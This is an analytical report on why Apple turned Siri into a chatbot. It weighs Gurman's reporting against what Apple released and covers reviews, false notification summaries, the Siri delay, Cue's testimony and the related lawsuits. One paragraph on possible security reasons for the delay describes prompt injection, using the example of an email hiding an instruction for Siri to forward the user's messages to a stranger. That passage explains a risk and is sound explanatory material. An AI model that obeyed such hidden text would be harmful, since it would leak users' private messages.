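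In the June and November reports, Apple was looking for a model to run the Siri overhaul it had already promised customers, and neither report mentioned a chatbot. This fits the idea that the chatbot was a by-product of the overhaul, because Apple needed a strong model to plan errands, and a model that can do that can also chat. But it fits equally well with the idea that the wish for a chatbot came first. Some executives had wanted a rival to ChatGPT since the spring, and they would have wanted a stronger model to build one.

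### New people in charge of AI

Apple's AI leadership changed twice in 2025. In the spring, Giannandrea lost control of all product development, including Siri, because Cook no longer trusted him to get new products made, according to fellow executives quoted by MacDailyNews. Rockwell took over Siri and began reporting to Federighi. According to iClarified, Rockwell was at first reluctant to work under Federighi because of Federighi's past scepticism about AI. Giannandrea kept AI research and the language models, and told colleagues he was relieved Siri was somebody else's problem.

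Some executives were already discussing John Giannandrea's retirement but feared that the researchers he had brought in would leave too. On 1 December Apple announced that he was stepping down and would leave in the spring, as Bloomberg Law's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025) reports. Apple also hired Amar Subramanya, who had helped lead engineering for Gemini at Google, as a vice-president of AI under Federighi. Federighi was now in charge of all Apple's AI work.

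The leadership changes probably don't explain Apple's decision to build a chatbot. Giannandrea, who doubted that people wanted chatbots, had given up responsibility for Siri many months before he left his job, so he couldn't have blocked a new version of it that autumn. Subramanya had only just arrived. Gurman did write that the "strategic pivot follows" the leadership changes, and the chatbot arrived seven weeks after Giannandrea's departure.

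The change in Siri's leadership in the spring is a more likely explanation. Siri moved from a sceptic to Rockwell, who had wanted for a decade to put it at the centre of the iPhone. But other executives were pushing for a ChatGPT rival by May, and Rockwell reported to Federighi, who had the final say on software and would soon tell the press that a chatbot wasn't the goal.

### The report of 21 January 2026

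The fullest inside account of the plan is *Apple to revamp Siri as built-in iPhone, Mac chatbot* (Gurman, 2026), published on 21 January. The article described two releases, and Apple declined to comment. In the spring, iOS 26.4 would bring the long-promised personalised Siri, with better web search but the existing interface. Apple would then unveil a chatbot code-named Campos in June and release it in September as the main new feature of iOS 27 and the matching iPad and Mac systems.

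Campos would replace the existing Siri. Users would open it as before, by speaking or holding the side button, and could talk or type. Like ChatGPT, it would search the web, write text, generate images, summarise information and analyse uploaded files. It would also look through a user's files, songs, calendar and messages.

Apple's control of the operating system would let Campos do things on an iPhone that other companies' chatbots couldn't. It could see open windows, change settings, place calls and act inside Apple's own apps. A user could ask Siri to find a photo from a description and then crop it or change its colour. Someone in the email app could ask Siri to write a message to a friend about plans in the calendar. Gurman added that Campos might let Apple drop Spotlight.

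His sources also described the models. The spring update would use what Apple internally called Apple Foundation Models version 10, the Google-built system with 1.2 trillion parameters, on Apple's own Private Cloud Compute servers. Campos would use version 11, a more capable model comparable to Google's Gemini 3. The companies were discussing running that version on Google's servers and TPUs, chips that Google designs for AI. Apple was building Campos so that it could swap in other models later, and had tested it with Chinese ones, presumably for a launch in China.

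Apple had not yet decided how much the chatbot should remember about its users. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations and personal details when it answers, but Apple was considering sharply limiting this to protect privacy. The choice was difficult because Apple's software chief had criticized chatbots for not knowing their users. Even with limited memory, though, Siri could still get information about its users from their messages and photos.

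Apple was also testing the chatbot as a stand-alone app but, Gurman wrote, didn't plan to offer that version to customers.

### Plans with sources, reasons without

Gurman attributed the plans to people familiar with them but did not attribute the reasons to anyone. Apple "risked falling further behind rivals without its own chatbot", he wrote, because Samsung, Google and several Chinese phone makers had built conversational AI into their systems and such tools were becoming essential. He also wrote that OpenAI was becoming a competitor and was developing its own devices. It had hired several dozen Apple engineers, which annoyed Apple's executives and raised concerns that it threatened the company's underlying business.

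The remark about annoyed executives must have come from a source, and it's some evidence that Apple's leaders saw OpenAI as a threat. But Gurman didn't write that any of this was why they approved Campos. Much of the passage is probably his own analysis of why a chatbot made sense for Apple.

Other sites reported the analysis as fact. MacRumors wrote in its summary the same day that the popularity of chatbots "forced Apple executives to reconsider". In March, iClarified wrote that Federighi had resisted pushing people into a chat interface until the popularity of services like ChatGPT forced the company to adapt. The January article, at least, does not attribute that explanation to any source inside Apple.

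Commentators agreed more on whether Apple was changing direction than on how much. John Gruber of Daring Fireball welcomed a "180° turn on chatbots" and thought it inevitable because "the chat interface is just too useful". 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly replacing Siri interface with actual chatbot experience for iOS 27* noted that, from Apple's point of view, this chatbot was not bolted on the side. Federighi made much the same defence in June, and close readers of his earlier interviews could have anticipated it.

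### The spring update that never came

The timetable Gurman had reported began to slip within three weeks. On 11 February, in *Apple's latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags*, Gurman (2026) reported that tests of the personalised Siri had gone badly and that Apple was now spreading its features over later releases, possibly as late as iOS 27. Siri sometimes failed to process requests properly or took too long. It cut people off when they spoke quickly. It also sometimes passed questions to ChatGPT that it should have been able to handle itself.

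Siri's use of personal data was the feature most likely to be delayed. Test versions of iOS 26.5 included a switch that labelled this feature a "preview", which suggested that Apple was thinking of releasing it with a warning. Commands that chain several steps, such as finding a picture, editing it and sending it to someone, were also behind schedule.

Cassinelli notes in *CNBC: New Siri is “still on track to launch 2026”* that Apple told the television network CNBC the new Siri was still on track for 2026. That was accurate, because Apple had never publicly named a month. The March date was an internal target that, according to Gurman, was still in place in January. So his January story was probably right about the plan, but it didn't mention what he reported in February, that as recently as late 2025 Siri had been so sluggish that people working on it expected a delay of months.

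By 24 March he was reporting that the features promised in 2024 would arrive with iOS 27, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Overhaul* (2026). In *iOS 27's new Siri is coming*, Christoffel (2026) was still waiting for them on 1 April. Apple announced them in June as part of Siri AI. Its examples included finding a restaurant tip in a friend's message and a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Apple made no separate spring release and instead combined the two steps of the January plan.

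Campos already had a name and a release date when the spring update ran into trouble, so that setback can't be what drove Apple to build a chatbot, though the earlier failure, in 2025, might be. If the plan had held, iPhone owners would have spent about six months with a personalised Siri that wasn't a chatbot, and Apple would have learned whether that was enough for them.

### How the app appeared

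Details of the Siri app emerged gradually. In January it was reported to be a test version that customers would never see. In February Gurman still called it a test, but said it let users manage their earlier conversations. On 24 March he reported that the chatbot could come with a dedicated app where people could view past chats in a list or grid, search them and mark favourites. On 29 March, ten weeks before Apple announced the app, he described one much like those for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, along with a way to connect other companies' chatbots, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Rumored to Feature All-New Siri App With 'Extensions' Feature* (2026).

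MacRumors wrote in March that Apple's plans had presumably changed, and that it had never been clear how a chatbot would work without a place to keep several conversations. One of its readers concluded instead that "Gurman was wrong. Again".

It is more likely that Apple changed its plan than that Gurman's reporting was wrong. In June, Federighi admitted that Apple had gone back and forth over this, which is about what one would expect if the app was out of the plan in January and in it by March. He had no reason to protect Gurman's record. A change of plan also fits his claim that Apple made the app because people needed their old conversations, since the test app described in the February report had the same purpose.

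### The January claims against the product

The table compares what Gurman wrote in January with what Apple announced and released. It also shows how firmly he stated each claim, because he presented some as settled and others as still under discussion.

| Claim in January 2026 | How Gurman put it | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple would unveil the chatbot in June | Apple's aim | Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June | Right |
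| Apple would release it in September | Apple's aim | The beta came out on 14 September | Right |
| People would summon it by voice or the side button | Settled | Both work, and so does a swipe from the top of the screen | Right |
| It would answer from the web, read the screen, use personal data and act in apps | Settled | Apple announced all four | Right |
| It would rely on a custom model from Google's Gemini team | Settled | Apple and Google built the models together | Right |
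| It would run on Google's servers, on TPUs | Under discussion | The most capable model runs in Google Cloud, on NVIDIA chips | Partly right |
| Customers would get no stand-alone app | Settled | iOS 27 has a Siri app | Wrong |
| The personalised Siri would come first, in iOS 26.4 | Settled | It came as part of Siri AI, in iOS 27 | Wrong |
| Apple might drop Spotlight | Possible | Apple kept it and built Siri into it on the iPad and Mac | Did not happen |
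| Apple might sharply limit what Siri remembers about users | Under discussion | Apple announced a saved history but no such limit | Unresolved |
| Apple pays Google about $1 billion a year | Settled | The companies disclosed no terms | Unconfirmed |

Five of Gurman's eleven claims were right. He deserves little credit for the two dates, because Apple shows its new operating systems every June and releases them every September. Anyone who knew that a chatbot was coming in iOS 27 could have given both. The features were also easier to guess than they look, because Apple had promised three of the four in 2024.

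Nobody could have worked out from Apple's habits that it was building a chatbot, seven months after its software chief had dismissed the idea, or that some of it might run outside Apple's own data centres. Gruber wrote in January that using outside data centres would be "a policy shift indeed, if that comes to pass". Apple has since made that shift. It says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it now runs some Apple Intelligence work on Google Cloud, its first use of third-party data centres for the system.

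The chips were different from the ones Gurman named. Apple says that its most capable server model runs on NVIDIA's graphics processors in Google Cloud, while its other server models are built for Apple's own chips. Apple used TPUs to train the models. NVIDIA confirms its part in the arrangement and says that the models draw on the technology behind Gemini. Gurman had also presented Google's servers and Private Cloud Compute as alternatives, but Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. This mix of correct and incorrect details is what one would expect from a source who knew of talks between the companies in January but not how they would end.

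The model numbers are impossible to check. Apple calls the released family its third generation, and "version 11" may be its engineers' own numbering. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that the new Siri's model has 1.2 trillion parameters, but it may well have taken that number from Gurman's earlier reporting rather than confirmed it independently. Gurman had given the number for the spring update's model and said the chatbot would use a more capable one. Apple's article on the models gives no such figure for the server versions.

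Gurman reported in May that the app would offer chats that delete themselves, according to iClarified's *Apple to Launch Standalone Siri App With Auto-Deleting Chats in iOS 27* (2026). This would limit how long a record lasts, but it wouldn't settle the question under discussion in January, which was how much Siri may learn from the record while it exists.

### From plans to motives

Gurman's sources clearly knew a lot about Apple's plans, but they may not have known the reasons for them. Many people have access to release targets, test software and details of supplier talks. An engineer who tests iOS 26.5 can describe its bugs exactly without having heard the executives discuss why they wanted a chatbot.

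One entry in the table, that Apple's executives didn't intend to give customers an app, comes close to a claim about what they had in mind. It was probably true in January but was out of date by March. Intentions at Apple were evidently changing from month to month, so a source may correctly report a position that someone else is already arguing against.

The reported reasons for the chatbot have also changed more than the reported facts. In May 2025 iClarified's summary of Businessweek suggested that a capable chatbot in Siri could protect Apple if it lost Google's large payments for search, which an antitrust case then threatened. In January 2026 the reasons given were rival phones and OpenAI, and by March the main one was ChatGPT's popularity. These reasons don't contradict one another, and all may have mattered. But accounts of the Google deal stayed much the same from November to June.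 The changing reasons are what one would expect if reporters were supplying some of the explanation themselves, and Gurman had been saying since September that Apple ought to release a chatbot.

The sources also had interests of their own. Businessweek's sources described Giannandrea after he had lost responsibility for Siri, when colleagues were discussing whether he should retire. Blaming his scepticism for Apple's slow start would have suited those who had taken over his work.

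Accounts of what executives told their colleagues are more reliable than accounts of what they felt, because a listener can repeat a remark without guessing at the thinking behind it. The best evidence in this reporting that Apple's leaders felt threatened is therefore Cue's warning that the company could lose its place at the top. But he was reportedly talking about AI in general, and someone who shared his fear could have concluded that Apple needed a much better Siri without concluding that it needed a chatbot.

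## How Apple Intelligence was received and why the promised Siri was late

When Businessweek reported Eddy Cue's warning in May 2025, iPhone owners had been using Apple Intelligence for about half a year. Reviewers had mostly found it disappointing, Apple had suspended one feature because it garbled the news, and the personalised Siri was late. People outside Apple could try the released features, so there is much better evidence about how those features performed than about what executives were thinking.

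### The first reviews

Apple (2024) released the first features on 28 October, promising "a more natural and capable Siri", help with writing, and summaries of notifications and emails. *Tech expert reviews the highlights and lowlights of new Apple Intelligence*, Fowler's review for The Washington Post, drew on months of testing on his own phone. He liked the short summaries in his email inbox and Apple's caution about privacy, but the notification summaries were badly wrong at least once or twice a day. One turned a headline about a general telling John Kelly why he must endorse Kamala Harris into "Steve Anderson urges Harris to endorse Harris." Fowler wouldn't have blamed anyone for leaving Apple Intelligence switched off.

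MacStories' *Apple’s Commitment to AI Is Clear, But Its Execution Is Uneven* calls most of the features "unfinished and unpolished", though its reviewer praised the tool that erases objects from photos and a setting that holds back unimportant notifications. Other reviews were more positive about the summaries. AppleInsider's *iOS 18.1 & iPadOS 18.1 review* describes them as very useful for sorting email and keeping up with news feeds, and Android Authority's *24 hours with Apple Intelligence* (2024) recommends them but calls everything else "meh".

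Reviewers mostly complained that Siri couldn't handle everyday tasks. It couldn't use Fowler's calendar to tell him when his next haircut was. The MacStories reviewer found that Siri could now follow a string of questions about Rome (the time, the weather, how to get there) but was otherwise "the same old Siri". He wanted it to understand his personal information and work inside his apps. Apple had already promised this personalised Siri. Fowler also wrote that Siri wasn't as smart as the leading chatbots and couldn't hold a spoken conversation as they could.

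Apple had made a similar comparison itself. om.co's *Waiting for Apple's Intelligence* (2024) quotes a Bloomberg report on internal studies in which ChatGPT was 25% more accurate than Siri and could answer 30% more questions. Some people at Apple thought its generative AI was more than two years behind the leaders. The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what Apple asked, because a test full of timers and phone calls would favour Siri, while a test of general knowledge would favour ChatGPT. The studies are more relevant to chatbots than the reviews are. Apple already had one way to address the gap, which was to let Siri pass questions to ChatGPT.

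### False headlines

Apple Intelligence reached the UK in December 2024. That week, it produced an iPhone notification under the name of BBC News that read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The notification's other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, so readers had little reason to doubt the first. The BBC complained to Apple.

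In November, Apple's software had apparently produced the summary "Netanyahu arrested" from a New York Times report that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. A journalist at ProPublica drew attention to a screenshot of the summary, but the BBC could not independently verify it. A summary of two or three words loses the difference between a warrant and an arrest unless the model gives that difference priority. Willison (2024) understood that the summaries came from a small Apple model, with 3 billion parameters, that ran on the phone itself.

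Apple did not respond until January, when it offered only an update to make the role of AI clearer. Critics thought this was inadequate. After another error in a summary of Washington Post stories, Apple switched off summaries for all news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025). Summaries from other apps would appear in italics.

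Notification summaries for news apps came back in a test version of iOS 26 that July. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could choose which categories of notifications to summarize, so they could include messages but leave out news. The news option carried a warning in red, which AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines." A month after the general release, 9to5Mac thought the summaries seemed better, but gave no error count.

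This episode damaged Apple's reputation, but it's weak evidence that the company changed its mind about chatbots. Notification summaries put AI inside something people already use, as Federighi and Joswiak wanted. The summaries' failure showed a weakness in that approach, because people who glance at a lock screen haven't asked a question and may not think to check the answer. But Apple responded by repairing the feature and labelling it more clearly. The misreported arrest could also reasonably have made Apple more nervous about letting a model talk to users at length.

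### What owners told surveys

Ordinary owners may have been happier than the reviewers. The investment bank Morgan Stanley surveyed 3,300 US consumers in February and March 2025. About 1,400 had an iPhone, and 450 had one that could run Apple Intelligence, according to MacTrast's *50% of Survey Respondents Say They’re Willing to Pay at Least $10*. PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley* reports that 80% of the eligible owners had used Apple Intelligence in the previous six months. It also reports a net promoter score of 53, which means at least 53% rated their willingness to recommend it at 9 or 10 out of 10. The score is that percentage minus the percentage who gave a rating of 6 or below.

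A sample of 450 gives a margin of error of about four points on the 80% figure, too small to change the overall conclusion. The measure of use is a bigger problem, since someone who tried a feature once can count the same as someone who relies on it every day. Morgan Stanley was also telling investors that iPhone owners viewed Apple Intelligence more positively than the investors did, although it accepted that much of the public criticism was warranted.

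The technology site CNET got gloomier answers when it commissioned YouGov to survey 2,201 US adults online in May 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers unwilling to pay for AI features*. Of the smartphone owners, 29% didn't find AI features helpful and didn't want more of them, up from 25% earlier, and only 11% would upgrade a phone to get them, according to EMARKETER's *Interest in on-device AI continues to decline, consumers aren’t willing to pay*. These figures cover every make of phone, so they reflect opinion of phone AI in general more than of Apple's version. Some of the indifference came from unfamiliarity, since 20% didn't know how to use the features. Even among owners of iPhones that could run Apple Intelligence, only 43% were familiar with it in September 2024, according to a separate YouGov poll described in Dsouza (2024), *What do iPhone users want from Apple Intelligence?*

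In the two surveys, just over half of Morgan Stanley's respondents said they would pay at least $10 a month for Apple Intelligence, whereas 3% of CNET's said they would pay extra for AI on a phone. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Morgan Stanley asked people the most they would pay for unlimited access, which invites them to name a price for something they currently get free. Neither figure reliably predicts what customers would do.

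*Do You Use It?* (2025), a poll by TidBITS, a long-standing publication for Apple users, asked readers about each Apple Intelligence feature separately. The most common answer was "Haven't used it", and TidBITS summed up the results as weak adoption. That answer included people whose devices were too old, people who had turned Apple Intelligence off and people who had never heard of the feature. Readers chose whether to take part, and many were clearly irritated with Apple. Several complained that they couldn't answer "negative impact".

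In the early results, only three features had made a difference to more people than they hadn't. Two were for photos, and the third was ChatGPT in Siri. One reader wrote that he would like an Apple Intelligence app he could "just open and ask for responses", instead of AI embedded in other software. Michael Tsai had never heard anyone wish for an Apple chatbot, but this request was close to that. Others in the same discussion already used ChatGPT or Perplexity directly and seemed content to keep doing so.

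A poll by SellCell deserves less weight. PhoneArena's *A majority of iPhone and Galaxy users say AI is worthless* reports that 73% of iPhone users and 87% of Samsung users in the poll saw little or no value in phone AI. SellCell helps people sell used phones, so it has a commercial interest in stories about what makes owners upgrade, and its respondents may not be typical. Greg Sterling, an analyst quoted by TechNewsWorld, also noted that Apple was releasing the features a few at a time and thought a survey would get different results in a year or two.

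### The version Apple abandoned

By early 2025 the personalised Siri was the feature most likely to change people's minds, but in March Apple said it would take longer than expected. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) reports that features due soon would now arrive "in the coming year", and that Apple took down a 2024 advertisement for them, over which customers later sued. *Apple admits it’s not ready to roll out Siri AI* (Liedtke, 2025) reports that Federighi told the audience at the June conference that the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar".

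Federighi gave Ulanoff a fuller explanation after the keynote. Apple had planned two software architectures for the new Siri. Version one was working shortly before the June 2024 conference, and Apple was confident it could release it by December or, failing that, by spring. Engineers then spent months improving its searches and connecting it to more app actions. It got better, but Federighi said its design kept it from reaching the quality customers expected, however long Apple worked on it. In the spring Apple gave up on it and moved to version two, "a deeper end-to-end architecture" that it had been developing alongside.

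Federighi denied that this meant starting again. Version one was "sort of half of the V2 architecture", he said, and Apple was now extending that half across the whole of Siri. Version two was also running inside Apple by June 2025, but it wasn't yet good enough. This time he refused to give a release date.

Bloomberg's reporting that spring fits this account. In March it reported that Robby Walker, then a senior Siri manager, had told staff the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. The Businessweek article in May described Siri as split between older software for familiar commands, such as timers and calls, and newer software for requests that needed personal data. Employees said joining the two had produced one bug after another.

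An assistant that fails on one request in three or one in five is less useful than that rate suggests, because people don't know which request will fail. If they have to check a flight time in the original email, they might as well have looked there first. In the CNN commentary *Apple’s AI isn’t a letdown. AI is the letdown*, Morrow argued that a bot that is 80% accurate isn't a very useful consumer product. She blamed language models rather than Apple, and doubted that customers were demanding AI. If she was right, delaying Siri was sensible, and building a chatbot would only have given Apple's customers more answers to check.

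### Why joining two systems causes errors

Apple hasn't published the design of version one, but an example shows why this kind of system is hard to make reliable. Suppose a user asks, "When does Mom's flight land?" and then says, "Set an alarm an hour before that."

1. Some part of the software has to decide which system should handle the question. The language model can search the user's email for the booking, but the word "flight" could also send the question to an ordinary web search.
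2. If the choice is right, the model finds the email, picks out the flight and checks the arrival time.
3. The user asks for an alarm. Alarms belong to the older system, so the request goes there.
4. The older system needs a time, and all it has is the word "that". The arrival time is in the other system's record of the conversation, so the software has to pass it across in a form the older system accepts.
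5. If the user adds, "Actually, make it two hours", the software has to recognise a correction to the alarm, and both systems need to know that the alarm exists.

The Siri that Apple released in 2024 sometimes failed at the first step by looking for an answer in the wrong place. After asking about people in his contacts, the MacStories reviewer asked, "Who is Brad Pitt?" Siri replied that he had no contact by that name. When he asked about the weather in between, Siri gave him a short biography of the actor. In another test, he asked a question that needed the web and then asked what his wife, Jennifer, had told him about Christine. Siri returned Google results, including an obituary for someone called Jennifer Christine. After he asked who Jennifer was, the same question brought up the right message. He was testing the released Siri, not version one, but having to choose between systems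 makes mistakes like these more likely.

Small failures also add up. If a request takes four steps that each work 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole request works about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). At 90% a step, it works about 66% of the time, which is close to the range Walker reportedly gave. Four steps is only an illustration, but it shows how each part could do well in tests while the whole product failed too often to release.

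A fix for one request can cause errors in others. If engineers adjust the first step so that "Who is Brad Pitt?" goes to the web, "Who is Jennifer?" may wrongly go there too. Chen and colleagues had described a similar problem in the older Siri, which misread "Spell volume" because its words resembled those of other commands.

In an end-to-end design, one language model reads each request along with the earlier conversation. If the request requires an action, such as setting an alarm, the model names the action and supplies the details, and ordinary software carries it out. Engineers call this tool calling. The model can still pick the wrong action or invent a detail, but it doesn't have to pass the meaning of a word like "that" to a second system that interprets language differently.

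Other companies were struggling with this too. *Siri's Growing Pains*, from the Wisconsin School of Business, quotes CNBC as saying that all consumer voice assistants had trouble with wrong answers and with automating tasks, and that Amazon had announced a better Alexa but not yet released it.

Security may also have played a part. In March 2025 Willison pointed out that nobody had solved prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. An email could contain a line telling Siri to forward the user's other messages to a stranger. The danger grows when an assistant can both read private messages and act in apps, as the personalised Siri was going to. Apple's executives didn't cite this risk, though it would have been a good reason to wait. It also doesn't explain the change of architecture, since the second version would read the same emails.

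### Whether the 2024 demonstration was real

The delay led some people to suspect that the Siri Apple showed in June 2024 was "demoware", software that exists only to produce a demonstration. TechRadar's *I believed in Apple Intelligence, but Apple let me down* repeats John Gruber's point that Apple hadn't even offered a guided demonstration, either at the June conference or at the iPhone launch that September. Federighi and Joswiak denied the charge in the Wall Street Journal interview. "We were filming real working software, with a real large language model," Federighi said, according to MacRumors.

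Both sides could be right, because a film shows only that the software worked at least once. If a request succeeded two times in three, filming it three times would give about a 96% chance of at least one good take, and Apple could also choose the questions and fill the phone with tidy emails. Outsiders would have learned far more by typing in their own questions, but Apple didn't give them the chance. Most plausibly, Apple had a working prototype and badly misjudged how far it was from a product, which is close to what Federighi said. He didn't explain why Apple promised the features before finding out how well they worked on ordinary people's phones, except to say that the world wanted a complete picture of Apple's plans.

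### Rockwell's version

A year later, Mike Rockwell gave a different account. Smith (2026), in *Apple explains why the big Siri AI revamp took so long*, quotes him as saying that "last year" Apple had built a first version that was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri" and used tool calling. "We had it working," he said, but it wasn't "delivering on the vision and the experience" Apple wanted. Apple chose its other design, which needed much more extensive changes, then tore Siri "to the ground" and rebuilt it on the company's new models.

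Federighi had said that version one wasn't reliable enough but that it made up about half of version two. According to Christoffel, Rockwell spoke at a press session after the 2026 keynote. He said that the first version worked but wasn't ambitious enough, and he made it sound as if Apple had rebuilt everything. The two may have been describing the same decision, with Rockwell presenting it more favorably once Apple had a new product to promote.

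Rockwell may instead have meant a later version, since "last year" was 2025 and Federighi's version one was already running by June 2024. In January 2026 Apple reportedly still planned to release a personalised Siri with the old interface that spring, which sounds much like an incremental improvement. If that was the version Apple dropped, its engineers had gone beyond fixing a broken feature and built a second Siri that could carry out tasks, but Apple chose one that could also hold conversations. However, Gurman reported slow responses and failed requests that February, which makes it doubtful that this Siri was working well enough to release.

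On either reading, Federighi had given one reason for the delay and Rockwell gave two: Siri failed too often, and it fell short of "the vision." Apple could fix the failures and still release exactly what it had promised in 2024, but the second reason implies that someone had a bigger idea of what Siri should be. The first thing Rockwell mentioned about the rebuilt Siri was that it had its own app.

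### From a failing Siri to a chatbot

Apple had good reason to improve Apple Intelligence after the reviews, the false headlines and the delay, but it could have done so without building a chatbot. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence Feels Like a Rush Job Because It Probably Is* quotes Jason Snell of Macworld, who thought Apple could manage without the best language model, or borrow one, as long as its features were a pleasure to use. Apple could have followed that advice by fixing the summaries, improving the writing tools and delivering a Siri that knew about users' haircuts and flights. That would have resolved most of the reviewers' complaints without giving Siri an app or saved conversations.

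To decide on a chatbot, Apple's executives also had to believe that a Siri that did tasks reliably wouldn't be enough, because people had started to judge it by what ChatGPT could do. Fowler's review, Apple's internal comparison and the TidBITS poll all show signs of this. In the poll, ChatGPT was one of the few parts of Apple Intelligence that readers valued. Dipanjan Chatterjee, an analyst at Forrester, complained to Liedtke in June 2025 about the "yawning void" where an "intuitive, interactive AI experience" should be, which would have to do more than look up a flight time. But the MacStories reviewer mostly wanted the Siri he'd been promised, and CNET's respondents weren't asking for more AI of any kind.

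Apple could also have ended up with a chatbot without any view on whether users wanted one, if free-form conversation was a by-product of moving Siri to a single language model. The Siri app is harder to explain this way, because Apple had to decide to add it and design it.

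## What testimony, lawsuits and regulators' findings show

Eddy Cue testified under oath in federal court that people were using AI instead of searching the web in Safari. A month later, Craig Federighi told interviewers that a chatbot had never been Apple's goal. In 2025 an advertising watchdog, customers, shareholders and a rival AI company challenged Apple's claims about Siri or its choice of ChatGPT to assist Siri. Some of these records show what Apple was worried about, and one describes how its arrangement with OpenAI was working out, but none covers the decision to build a chatbot.

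### Cue on Safari, search and the iPhone

Cue testified on 7 May 2025 in the US government's antitrust case against Google. The court was considering how to remedy Google's search monopoly, and one option was to stop Google paying Apple to be Safari's default search engine. Cue said that searches in Safari had just fallen for the first time in 22 years, and he blamed AI (Fortune, 2025). Before AI, he said of Google's rivals, "none of the others were valid choices." *An Apple exec's words took a bite out of Google* (Fortune, 2025) reports that Apple was now "actively looking" at changing Safari so that people could use AI instead of a search engine.

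Asked how businesses were adjusting to AI, he said people would still need toothpaste in 20 or 40 years, but "you may not need an iPhone 10 years from now," according to TechSpot. Courthouse News' *Apple exec testifies AI may replace iPhones in 10 years* (2025) interpreted this to mean that AI could make the phone unnecessary. He said "may" and was comparing technology with toothpaste, so this was hardly a forecast. But it's unusual for a senior Apple executive to suggest that the company's main product might not last.

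Google responded the next day that its total number of searches was still growing, including those from Apple's devices, according to a statement quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Back On 'AI Hurting Search' Testimony*. Both companies could be right, because Cue was describing one browser in one month, whereas Google was counting every search from an Apple device, which would include searches in its own app. Google's statement gave no separate figure for Safari.

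Evans (2025) notes that the $20 billion a year Google paid Apple gave Cue a motive to tell the court that the market was already competitive. If AI was drawing people away from Google anyway, the court had less reason to ban the payments. In Daring Fireball's *Eddy Cue, on the Stand in U.S. v. Google Trial* (2025), John Gruber calls Cue's evidence "the perfect testimony" for that purpose, though he also thinks it was true. When Cue testified earlier in the same case, in September 2023, he supported Google's argument that it dominated because its search engine was better, according to Fortune (2023). His emphasis had changed by 2025, but his evidence helped to protect the payments both times.

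The fall in Safari searches is probably real, because Cue would have taken a serious risk by inventing it under oath, but his explanation for it is only an opinion. His worry about AI also seems genuine, since Businessweek's sources said later that month that he had told colleagues much the same thing in private, when he wasn't trying to persuade a judge. The two accounts are good evidence that at least one of Apple's most senior executives saw AI as a threat to the company's business in the spring of 2025.

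Cue's answer to the threat was to offer other companies' AI in Safari. Evans lists OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic as possible suppliers. Apple had already done something similar with ChatGPT in Siri, and offering AI in Safari might have let it charge AI companies for a prominent place, as it charges Google. An Apple chatbot could have hurt the services business by answering questions that people would otherwise have typed into Google. That would matter less if people were giving up those searches anyway, so the fall in Safari searches may have weakened one argument against building a chatbot. Nothing in the reported testimony suggests that Cue drew this conclusion.

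### The customers who sued over Siri

Customers first sued Apple in March 2025, the month it delayed the personalised Siri. They said Apple had advertised the iPhone 16 with Siri features that didn't yet exist. The Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the case centred on what the customers called "Enhanced Siri".

The Next Web's *Apple settles the consumer Siri lawsuit for $250m* reports that the two sides reached a deal in late 2025 and filed it with the court in May 2026. Apple would pay $250 million to people in the US who bought an iPhone 16 or iPhone 15 Pro between June 2024 and March 2025, at $25 to $95 per device. About 36 million people are eligible, and paying all of them even $25 would cost $900 million, so the deal depends on most of them not claiming. After an estimated $70 million in lawyers' fees,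 the fund would cover $25 payments for about 7 million devices.

Apple admits no wrongdoing. It told 9to5Mac that it had settled to "stay focused on doing what we do best", and pointed to the Apple Intelligence features it had already released. Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (2026) reports that a federal judge in San Jose gave preliminary approval on 17 July 2026, overruling objectors who said some buyers deserved more. The settlement still needs final approval, and AARP's *How to Claim Up to $95 From Apple's $250 Million Settlement* explains that payments depend on it.

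Because Apple settled, no court has decided whether the advertisements misled anyone. A judge reviewing a settlement considers whether its terms are fair to the customers, not whether their accusations are true. Apple may have expected to lose, or it may have thought $250 million was worth paying to avoid a trial about an embarrassing delay.

The case also concerned the personalised Siri in Apple's advertisements, not a chatbot. Apple could have given the customers what they wanted without letting Siri chat. *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* (Berg, 2026) notes that the customers counted free future AI updates among the benefits of the deal. The lawsuit gave Apple another reason to finish the personalised Siri, but if Bloomberg's sources were right, Apple was already considering something more ambitious when it settled in late 2025.

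### The watchdog and "Available Now"

The National Advertising Division, which reviews US advertisements as part of the industry's system of self-regulation, reached a conclusion about some of Apple's marketing. It isn't a government regulator, and companies can choose whether to follow its recommendations. Its full decision, published by AEF (2025), shows that the division opened the case itself during routine monitoring.

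The dispute was about an "Available Now" banner on Apple's website, which appeared above descriptions of several Apple Intelligence features. Customers could use some of them, including notification summaries, but others weren't available yet.

In April 2025 the National Advertising Division of BBB National Programs concluded that Apple's banner wrongly suggested all the advertised features were ready, and recommended that Apple change or drop the claim (*National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims*, 2025). The features at issue included Priority Notifications, two tools for making images and emoji, the ChatGPT option and the new Siri, according to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), a law firm's analysis.

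Apple complied but said it disagreed with the findings on "features that are available to users now", according to MacRumors' *Apple Complies With Recommendation to Remove 'Available Now' From Apple Intelligence Page* (2025). The personalised Siri still wasn't available, so Apple's objection did not cover the division's findings about it.

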